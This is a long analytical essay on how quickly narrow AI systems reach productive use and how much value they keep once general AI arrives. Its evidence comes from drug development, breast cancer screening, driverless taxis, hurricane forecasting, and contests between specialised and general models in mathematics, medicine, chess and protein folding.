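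Repeating METR's work at other companies could provide evidence sooner. The 1.4-fold figure for all developers would rise towards Anthropic's if AI were speeding up research everywhere. If Anthropic's rate fell back, the November forecasts would lose most of their support. Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds at which planners should give up the assumptions behind long timelines: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. OpenAI would probably reach the second threshold if it met its target for March 2028.

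The length of task that AI can do reliably will also help show which forecasters are right. The institute's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that, by 2030, AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028. In May 2026 the best model METR had tested could handle tasks of about three hours, and Todd thinks AI is on track to reach six hours by the end of the year.

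Answering Tadepalli would require evidence of the same improvement in work that nobody can score automatically. If agents automated most of AI research but barely improved at managing a building project or negotiating a contract, the date of an automated AI researcher would be of little use in predicting when most narrow systems will face competition.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that companies probably can't keep increasing computing power at the current rate beyond 2030, because a single cluster could cost $1 trillion. If general AI has not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year should start to fall.

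These observations would not settle how fast general AI spreads. To judge that, an owner could watch how long companies keep new models to themselves and how quickly customers in the owner's industry replace working software when a clearly better model goes on sale.

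## How long narrow systems take to reach productive use

The worked example assumes a deployment lag of two years. Real lags range from one storm season to more than a decade. They depend more on what people have to check before they rely on the AI than on how good it is.

| Field | Starting point | First real use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed drug (rentosertib) | Late 2019, when a company chose the target | Planned for September 2030 | Later |
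| AI for breast cancer screening | 2018, when regulators approved one program | June 2023 at a Stockholm hospital | Under way in Sweden; late 2029 or later in England |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | 2009, when Google began the project | 2020 on city streets, November 2025 on freeways | Not yet; 15 American cities |
| AI hurricane forecasts | By 2025 | 2025, in official US forecasts | Within the same season |

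### A new drug

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company identified the protein at the end of 2019.

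*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico Medicine used AI to find a molecule to take towards human trials in roughly 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) estimates that this stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, and the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts it at 3 to 5 years. AI therefore saved roughly 1 to 3.5 years.

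After that, Insilico's chief executive told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The first safety tests in people ended about 30 months after the search for a target began, according to the medical news site AJMC. A trial in 71 patients followed, with results published in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only 18 patients took that dose, so the company still needs a larger trial to show that the drug works.

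Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in that larger trial. The remaining steps come from the schedule that Proffitt reports:

| Step | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Produce the first results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
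| Wait for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 |

If everything goes to plan, getting from target to approval will take almost 11 years. The stage that AI sped up accounts for about 14 percent of that. Even if AI had found the target and designed the molecule in one day, approval would still be more than two years away.

AI might shorten the later stages too, because treating patients takes up little of the time. Patients take the drug for 12 weeks in the earlier trial and 52 weeks in the later one, which together make up about 15 months of the more than nine years between the finished molecule and approval. The longest remaining step is enrolment, in which each site has to find one patient every four months. Software that searches hospital records for eligible patients could help with that, and so could opening more sites. Software can't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment, which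 would require a regulator to accept a shorter trial.

The lag matters more to patients than to the company. Roughly half or more of the people given this diagnosis today will have died by September 2030.

### Breast cancer screening

In Sweden, two radiologists have traditionally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that method or to one supported by AI. The AI program marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

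According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

Transpara, the program in the trial, already had regulatory approval in 2018, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. The trial's final results came out in January 2026. Much of the wait was unavoidable, because the main question was whether AI would miss dangerous cancers, and a missed cancer becomes apparent only later. The researchers enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and then followed them for two years. They found 1.55 such cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than about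 18 percent, just inside the 20 percent limit the researchers had set.

Radiologists also had reason to be wary. Hospitals had tried older computer programs for two decades, and *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* explains that the programs led doctors to recall more women for further tests without finding enough extra cancers.

Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm moved faster. It ran its own trial with 55,581 women from April 2021 to June 2022, in which one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023. In the year between, staff worked with the authorities and suppliers on secure IT systems and on the legal and ethical rules, according to Nicholls in *One AI, one radiologist*. Since the change, the hospital has recalled 26 percent fewer women and found 12 percent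 more cancers, and its radiologists no longer work evenings and weekends to clear a backlog.

Many other Swedish regions have started to use AI. Kristina Lång, who led the larger trial, says adopting it mostly means connecting a program to existing IT systems.

Other countries are running their own trials before they decide. Norway is testing Transpara (Norwegian Institute of Public Health, *AIMS Norway*). In November 2026, England began a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Its registration had given May 2026 as the date of first enrolment (ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, 2025). The main analysis comes at the end of the trial, so England is unlikely to adopt AI nationally before late 2029, 11 years after Transpara's approval.

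Only some of this repeats the Swedish work. The English researchers want to know what AI would cost the National Health Service, and whether its accuracy varies between suppliers, X-ray machines and groups of women. They also plan to develop a way to monitor AI after a national rollout.

Testing later programs on stored images could shorten their lag. In the Australian study that gives Transpara's approval date, researchers ran the program on mammograms from 2017 and compared its scores with the women's outcomes over the next three years, so they didn't have to wait for new cancers to appear. The English trial will similarly use its own images to compare suppliers. These tests cannot show how radiologists react to a program's marks, so they are a better substitute for trials of later programs than for a trial of the first.

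### Driverless taxis

Waymo grew out of a project that Google began in 2009. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and began taking public riders on freeways in November 2025. Self-driving reaches productive use in stages, because each new city, road type and vehicle needs its own tests and permissions.

Even a routine expansion in California takes months. According to Waymo's application to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a new vehicle and new areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The commission received the application on 28 January 2026 and approved it on 14 August, almost nine months after the first approval (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). Its review took six and a half of those months. An AI could help write or read a passenger safety plan, but the commission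 would still decide how long to deliberate.

Waymo's freeway service shows that a system can also be taken out of use after it is deployed. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, attributes this to the cars sometimes failing to recognise a construction zone and sometimes putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July.

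California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November, after three of them entered an active closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. The state called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Freeway service had reached only five of Waymo's operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) and had run for roughly nine of its first twelve months.

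All this happened even though Waymo had a good safety record. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Officials were still concerned about an error that kept happening in the same kind of place.

Ruling out rare errors by driving takes a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 10 million miles, a company has to drive about 30 million miles without seeing it. A major software change can make part of that record outdated. Testing in simulated construction zones could reveal many faults earlier if the simulations resemble real zones. Waymo still tests in stages on closed courses and public roads before it opens a new service.

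### Weather and software

AI hurricane forecasts reached productive use much faster. Google DeepMind's cyclone model was among the best models in its first season at the US National Hurricane Center.

The center could move quickly because its forecasters could add the model to their blend without giving up any others. They also learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they can test the model on thousands of earlier cases from records of past storms. The main remaining delay is the wait for a season's worth of new storms, which AI cannot shorten.

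Software can reach productive use even sooner when its results are easy to check. If a company uses AI to rewrite an old program, engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences. They can repeat the comparison thousands of times overnight, and in most industries no outside agency has to approve the result. AI can shorten nearly every step, including writing the tests. The remaining delay is the time people take to decide whether the tests cover everything customers rely on. A bank or hospital would also add security checks and probably run the two versions side by side for a period.

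The city's plan-checking system from the first section falls between these cases. The city can test it on old building plans with known outcomes, but inspectors also need training, and lawyers have to settle who is responsible for a missed violation.

### Access and productive use

A survey can count a firm as an AI user long before AI changes how the firm works. Its employees might have a chatbot but use it only twice a month. Similarly, the American figures for August 2024 given earlier show many people using AI, but for few of their work hours.

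More recent research finds the same unevenness. Tewari cites surveys and administrative data from 2026 showing that firms are adopting AI rapidly, but that use is concentrated in certain industries and business functions, and among firms of certain sizes and with certain management practices. Tewari also cites field experiments in which AI made people more productive at some tasks and worse at others that were beyond its abilities. A firm therefore has to find out which of its own tasks AI improves and which it makes worse, and this takes longer than buying a licence.

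In the Swedish screening trial, installing the program would not have reduced the radiologists' work if two of them had still read every image. The 44 percent reduction came from a new rule about which images needed a second reader, and the researchers had to show that the rule was safe. A survey that recorded only whether a hospital had AI would miss that change.

Outside work, the effects are smaller still. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, spent several weeks away from work for his wedding and used AI only for searching and for creative tasks such as a seating chart. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he describes AI as being in the first five years of a 50-year spread through society. One person's experience is weak evidence. Lambert also makes an exception for knowledge work, where he thinks AI already is or will soon be as fundamental as electricity.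 That exception covers roughly half of the American economy and most of the narrow systems that general AI could replace soonest.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms that reorganise around AI may look less productive at first. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. It dips because staff spend time redesigning work, cleaning data and learning new methods. Accounts record their wages as a cost but mostly don't record the improved organisation as an asset. Later, the firm uses that unrecorded asset to produce more, and productivity seems to jump.

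Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $20 million of services a year. For two years, ten employees work on reorganising it around AI, and annual output falls to $18 million. From the third year, it rises to $22 million.

| Year | Output ($ million) | Output per employee | Total gain or loss since the start ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | $200,000 | – |
| 1 | 18 | $180,000 | −2 |
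| 2 | 18 | $180,000 | −4 |
| 3 | 22 | $220,000 | −2 |
| 4 | 22 | $220,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 22 | $220,000 | +2 |

Output per employee is above its old level in year 3, but the firm does not recover its losses until the end of year 4. If general AI made the new arrangement useless at the end of year 3, the firm would be $2 million worse off than if it had done nothing. Looking only at when a system reaches productive use therefore makes a deployment seem safer than it is, because the firm also has to recover its losses before general AI makes the arrangement useless.

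US national accounts for 2025 show heavy spending on AI but not yet the upturn in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that investment in information technology grew at annual rates of 36, 20 and 5 percent in the first three quarters of the year. Hardware imports offset much of the resulting boost to economic growth. The three economists left out the effects of AI adoption on productivity because they considered them too recent to measure reliably.

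Spending on data centres also doesn't reveal a J-curve, because statisticians count a data centre as investment when a company builds it. They miss the investment that customers make, because the hours the customers' staff spend on it look like ordinary work. Data centres will also add to economic output as they sell their services, whether or not the buyers use those services well. Output could therefore rise early because of AI companies' sales, while most of their customers are still in the dip.

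The absence of an upturn doesn't settle much either, because the J-curve predicts none in the early years, and there would also be none if AI were of little use to most firms. Results from organisations that reorganised early are more informative. Capio Sankt Göran's figures since 2023 suggest that it is past its dip, though it is one hospital reporting on its own project.

Some firms may be holding back altogether. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. The researchers think uncertainty made waiting more valuable. If so, many firms have not yet begun the reorganisation that would eventually produce an upturn.

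### Which deployments fit in the time available

The next table shows how many years of use a project started now would get, given each of these lags and four possible dates on which general AI displaces the narrow system. The first lag is an assumption. The lag for a national screening trial allows three years for the trial and one for installation.

| Project | Lag | Displaced in 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
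|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription for an office | Days | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Weather model added to existing ones | 6 months | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Driverless taxis in a new Californian area | 9 months | 1.3 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 |
| Screening program, relying on existing trials | 1 year | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Screening program, with a new national trial | 4 years | none | 1 | 6 | 16 |
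| Drug entering its final trial | 4 years | none | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Drug for a newly found target | 10.8 years | none | none | none | 9.2 |
| New kind of vehicle, from first research to freeways | 16 years | none | none | none | 4 |

A system like the one in the worked example, which needs three years of use to recover its cost, would not do so in any row of the table if general AI displaced it within two years. If displacement took five years, the system would recover its cost if its lag were two years or less. That includes screening where a hospital accepts evidence from elsewhere, but not where the country requires its own trial. Ten years would be enough for screening that needs a national trial, while a new drug or a new kind of vehicle would need closer to 20.

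The rows for drugs are too pessimistic because a drug keeps working after general AI arrives and loses its market only when a better treatment reaches patients.

Nobody knows when general AI will arrive, so an owner also needs to estimate the chance that it arrives during the lag. If the hazard rate is constant and the median arrival time is ten years, that chance is 7 percent for a one-year lag, 24 percent for a four-year lag and 53 percent for the lag for a new drug. If the median is three years, the chances are 21, 60 and 92 percent.

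### If general AI has to wait as well

The arrival of general AI before a narrow system reaches productive use would matter much less if general AI then faced the same delays. A hospital that wanted two years of evidence about the cancers a narrow program missed would have just as much reason to want it for a general one. The dates above provide a test of this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

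Let A be the number of years until general AI arrives, N the narrow system's remaining lag and G the lag that general AI would face in the same job. If the narrow system enters use first, its years of use are:

A + G − N

If the two lags are equal, they cancel out, and the narrow system gets A years of use however slow the approval process is. A system already in use has no remaining lag, so it gets A + G years. The table assumes that general AI arrives in five years.

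| Screening program | General AI needs 4 more years | 1 more year | No extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use | 9 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Four years from use | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |

The first row shows why slow approval can benefit an owner who has already been through it. The second row depends entirely on whether general AI would need as long as its predecessor.

A general system would probably need less time in breast screening. By the early 2030s, England should have hundreds of thousands of mammograms with known outcomes, radiologists who are used to working with AI, and a method for comparing programs. A general system could be tested on the stored images within days. Waymo's history suggests the same pattern. The company took 11 years to reach its first public driverless rides, but waited only nine months for permission to use a new vehicle in new areas. Whoever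 deploys first does much of the work of producing the evidence and rules that later systems rely on, including the systems that replace theirs.

On the other hand, a general system is harder to test because it can do many things the test does not cover. It might also change more often, and a regulator that approved one version for mammograms could reasonably ask for new evidence after an update. Waymo's freeway service shows that a problem can return after it seemed solved.

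Among existing products, drugs would have the most protection from rivals designed by general AI. If general AI arrived in December 2031 and designed a better treatment for lung scarring that day, the treatment would reach patients in early 2041 at rentosertib's pace, and rentosertib would have been on the market for more than ten years by then. If general AI could eliminate every delay except 15 months of treatment and six months of review, the new treatment would arrive in September 2033, after rentosertib had been on the market for three years. Much of the difference comes from enrolment, paperwork and planning, which general AI could plausibly speed up. The rest depends on how much evidence regulators demand.

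Hurricane forecasting offers almost no such protection, because one season beside the existing models could be enough to test a general system.

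## Whether narrow systems keep their value after general AI arrives

Approval and testing can delay general AI's entry into a market. Once it enters, the share a narrow system keeps depends on whether general AI does the job better or more cheaply, and on whether general AI has a reason to use the narrow system as a tool. The closest evidence comes from comparisons between specialised systems and general-purpose models. General-purpose models have done better in mathematics and finance, specialised systems are still far ahead in chess and protein structure prediction, and the result in medicine is disputed.

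### Where general models took the lead

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school pupils write proofs for six hard problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

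Twelve months later, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini scored 35 on that year's problems, working from their ordinary wording and within the contest's time limit. But this version was partly specialized, because Google had given it extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions and some hints about the contest (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, without tools, and OpenAI said it had not built that model for the olympiad (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* covers both results).

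By July 2026 Claude Fable 5, a general model on sale for all kinds of work, could do better still, solving all six of that year's problems, according to *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). A language model from the Chinese company RedNote also scored 42, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The specialised systems of 2024 therefore kept their lead over a specially prepared general model for one year, and over an ordinary one for at most two.

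Specialised software can still reach the top score. Huawei's perfect result at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad came from an agent built for the contest, which turned the problems into formal statements and called algebra and geometry tools (Zhong, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, 2026). But additions like these can stop mattering once the underlying model is good enough. The AutoFyn report compared models running in their makers' own coding agents with the same models running in AutoFyn, a system for long tasks. AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score by 11.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2 points. It could not raise Fable 5's score, because that model already had full marks.

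BloombergGPT, a specialised language model for finance, never had much of a lead over general models. Bloomberg trained it partly on its own archive of financial documents and announced it in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Researchers who compared the two later that year found that GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tests they used. The archive may well have kept its value, since a later model could use it too.

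### The dispute over medical tools

Two studies from June 2026 disagree about OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed it. AI models judged the answers to 500 questions from two standard tests, and three doctors judged each answer to another 100 questions based on real queries from doctors (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

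*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. 149 doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.

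Each study has a weakness that may have favoured the system that won. General models may have seen the answers to the standard questions during training, and the NYU group took its real questions from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, which also ran the survey, and only 1.2 percent of the doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. Doctors may ask each tool different questions, so each kind of system may have won because it was tested on questions from its own users. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on questions from one of the standard tests, though by a smaller margin (14.1 points). Nobody can yet be sure whether general models have overtaken OpenEvidence, or when.

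The evidence is clearer for models that developers have only tuned on medical text. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent, well ahead of the best medical model. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) found that medical models scored about the same as the general models they came from, with the general model ahead in several cases. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found that, apart from Google's MedGemma, tuned models did no better than general ones on questions about HIV care. Tuning can still help a small model outperform larger ones. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a MedGemma model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3.

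OpenEvidence may be doing better than general models because of the features built around its language model. One paediatrician told Spichak that its answers are better partly because of the layout and the references. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. If many doctors work as he does, general models have already replaced OpenEvidence for difficult cases, but not for simple lookups such as drug doses.

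### Where specialised systems are still ahead

In chess, specialised systems are far ahead of general models. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate ratings for two general models and their own small chess model, Queen, on the scale the website Lichess uses for fast games. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives a rating on the same scale for a chess model that Google DeepMind built in 2024.

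| Player | Parameters | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's chess model | 270 million | 2895 |
| Median grandmaster | – | 2730 |
| Queen | 4 billion | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 2071 |

DeepMind's model is rated 694 points higher than Gemini, so by the usual rating formula it should score about 98 percent in a match between them. That figure is approximate because the ratings come from separate studies. Both general models also have newer versions, and general models have improved quickly at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only model tested that played better than the average Chess.com user.

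The gap is just as large in predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked four recent general models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without using tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, the general models averaged 0.15 to 0.22 across three sets of proteins, compared with about 0.14 for a random shape. ESMFold, a specialised program published in 2023, averaged 0.75 to 0.90 on the same proteins.

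General models do better when the question is simpler. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, tested whether general models could predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. For 12 of the proteins, a search found no similar sequence whose structure had been released before June 2026. On these, 37 percent of the pairs that Claude Fable 5.2 named were correct, compared with 8 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 percent expected by chance. They didn't run a specialised program for comparison, but they cite results from 276 tasks that involve ranking variants of a protein. On those tasks, the best general model beat most programs that work from the sequence alone and lost to the leading specialist. The specialist's lead there is already small, though specialists' lead looks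 enormous on another test of protein knowledge.

There is less direct evidence on weather. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, find that nobody has yet shown language models to be better than specialised models at predicting how a series of numbers will continue. In one study they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy the same or improved it. *Zephyrus* (2025) gave weather data and tools to language models that are now more than a year old. The models got 14 to 38 percent of the hard tasks right and failed completely at forecasting the global climate over three months.

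### Why some specialised systems last

The main reason is probably the kind of data involved. Proofs, company reports and medical advice are all text, which is what general models mostly learn from. Cyclone models learn from measurements of the atmosphere, and protein-folding programs learn from the positions of atoms. Developers could train general models on such data too, but this may make the models worse at other tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, on proteins, its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4 to 70.3 percent. A much larger model might learn the same material with a smaller drop.

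Cost and speed also favour specialised systems. Queen has about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading general models, by its developers' estimate, and so needs far less computing for each word it writes. The difference adds up in jobs that need many runs. A forecasting centre that computes 1,000 possible outcomes for a storm four times a day over a 120-day season would spend $4,800 with a specialised system at one cent a run, or $480,000 with a general system at a dollar a run. The general system would have to be a good deal more accurate to justify the extra cost. Published comparisons rarely help buyers weigh these costs. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on agents reported running costs.

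A record of reliability takes time to build. Mungall and Joachimiak found that general models stated their mistakes about proteins as confidently as their correct answers. Forecasters who have used a model for several seasons know where it tends to go wrong, and they lose that knowledge when they switch. AlphaProof had stronger protection, because a computer could check every step of its proofs, but it still lost its lead. The olympiad's graders could check Gemini's proofs by reading them, so the contest gave no extra credit for machine checking. Machine checking might have been decisive in a job where nobody has time to read the output.

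Regulatory approval, such as Doctronic's agreement with Utah, protects a narrow system even if a general one is better. But the protection lasts only until the general system gets its own approval, so it delays competition and does little to preserve the narrow system's value afterward.

### When general AI uses the narrow system

General AI systems could use narrow systems even after people stop using them directly. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a future general system asked to play chess would download and run a chess engine, making it superhuman at chess even if its own language model played badly. Research agents already do something similar when they call protein-folding programs and read the results. The contests above mostly barred general models from using specialised programs, so they don't show what a customer could get from a general model that can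 use such programs.

Some researchers build the narrow system into the general one. Queen joins an existing chess engine, Leela, to a small general language model. Liu and colleagues joined Qwen to two existing protein models, with Qwen controlling when the system predicts a structure. They got their best results by leaving the structure model unchanged. Further training made it slightly worse, and in an earlier version, a structure model trained from scratch scored 0.27, while a pretrained one scored 0.67. The combined system was no more accurate than the protein models without Qwen.

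If general AI works this way, the public could keep the full benefit of a narrow system, or even gain more. An agent might run a protein-folding program thousands of times a week, where a biologist would have run it ten times. But heavier use would earn nothing directly for the makers of ESMFold or Google DeepMind's cyclone model, because both are free to download. An owner who charges for each run would do better, although an AI customer can compare every rival product in minutes and has no habits that keep it with one. The same system can therefore have a high residual share for the public and a low one for its owner.

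General AI could also build new narrow systems to replace old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the first examples used to train Queen to explain its moves, and Queen now plays far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A general AI that could do most of a machine-learning engineer's work might build a new cyclone model whenever it found a weakness in the old one. Specialised weather models would then remain in use for decades, though each one would last only a season or two.

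### What a system leaves behind

Some narrow systems produce things that stay useful after the systems themselves are obsolete. Insilico Medicine's design software could be obsolete by the time patients can buy rentosertib, the drug it helped design, but the drug would work just as well. The share of value that remains after general AI arrives should therefore be estimated separately for the software and the drug.

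An output's value after general AI arrives depends on how long general AI would take to reproduce it. Suppose a bank spends three years using a narrow tool to repair flaws in its software, and then general AI arrives and can find and repair every flaw in a week. The old repairs still work, but they save the bank only a week. Their main benefit was three years of safer software. A drug keeps its value longer because a replacement has to go through trials. Based on the dates in the previous section, a treatment designed by general AI would reach patients roughly two to nine years after general AI arrived, and rentosertib would keep most of its value until then.

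Data falls between the two. Liu and colleagues trained their system on 84,658 protein chains whose structures scientists had measured in laboratories, and reasoning can't fully replace a measurement nobody has made. General AI could more easily redo the work of cleaning up existing records. Mungall and Joachimiak found two proteins for which three general models disagreed with UniProt, a standard reference database, about which amino acid does the chemical work. For one of these proteins, the other evidence strongly favours the models.

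Training staff is the least certain of these investments. Radiologists who have learned when to distrust an AI's marks on a mammogram can use that skill with the next program, for as long as hospitals want a person to check. Knowing one product's menus stops being useful once the hospital replaces it.

### Two estimates

The estimates below compare a cyclone model with a model that analyses financial text over the first five years after general AI arrives. The probabilities are judgements, not measurements.

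Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that general AI keeps using the cyclone model, in which case 90 percent of the model's benefit continues. Otherwise, general AI produces something better and forecasters switch after one season, so the model provides one full year of benefit out of five, or 20 percent. The expected share of the benefit that continues is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20, or 48 percent.

The financial model competes with general models on text, where they are strongest, and has no licence to protect it. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that customers leave within six months, in which case the model keeps 10 percent of its five-year benefit. In the remaining cases, the owner's data and links to customers' systems preserve half of the benefit. On average, the model keeps 16 percent of the benefit.

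The table applies these shares to the system in the worked example, with a three-year median, a two-year lag and ten years of use. It assumes each share holds for as long as the system would have run.

| Case | Residual share | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone model, replaced after a season | 20% | −0.5 |
| Cyclone model, average | 48% | +14.1 |
| Cyclone model, still in use | 90% | +36.0 |
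| Financial model, replaced in six months | 10% | −5.7 |
| Financial model, average | 16% | −2.6 |
| Financial model, kept for its data and links | 50% | +15.1 |

The system breaks even at about 21 percent, so on average a project like the cyclone model is worth starting and one like the financial model is not. But the ranges overlap, since a financial model that keeps its customers does far better than a cyclone model that forecasters replace after a season. The averages also depend heavily on the chosen probabilities. If the chance that general AI keeps using the cyclone model were 20 percent, the model's average share would be 34 percent, and if the chance were 70 percent, it would be 69 percent.

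### How far past contests can be trusted

None of the winners in these contests was general AI, which could replace even narrow systems that look safe in 2026. Today's general-purpose models lose to specialised programs at chess and protein folding partly because nobody has trained them hard on either. General AI could collect the data and do that training itself, or build a better specialised program.

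However, general models' wins in olympiads and medical tests may overstate how much value narrow systems have lost. These tests score only proofs and answers, while a hospital also pays for references, privacy, support and someone to hold responsible. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, pointed out to Spichak that there is too little evidence that either kind of medical AI improves patients' health. Some test results are also suspect because the models may have seen the answers. This doesn't apply to the 2026 olympiad, whose problems came out after the models in the AutoFyn report had finished training.

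Forecasters could measure the specialised model's remaining value much more directly by comparing three setups over a storm season: the specialised model alone, a general agent alone, and the same agent with access to the specialised model. If the agent's forecasts got much worse without that access, the specialised model would still be contributing most of the value; if they hardly changed, it would be contributing almost none. Forecasters could also give the agent the storm records and a fixed budget, and ask it to build a replacement before the season began.

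Similar tests would work in other fields. Researchers could repeat the protein test with each new general model, with and without tools, and report the cost of each prediction. *Game Arena* (2026) describes repeated chess matches between general models, which rate them only against one another. Adding an engine of fixed strength would show whether the models were catching up with it. In medicine, an independent group could take half of its questions from OpenEvidence's users and half from ChatGPT's, then track the patients' outcomes.
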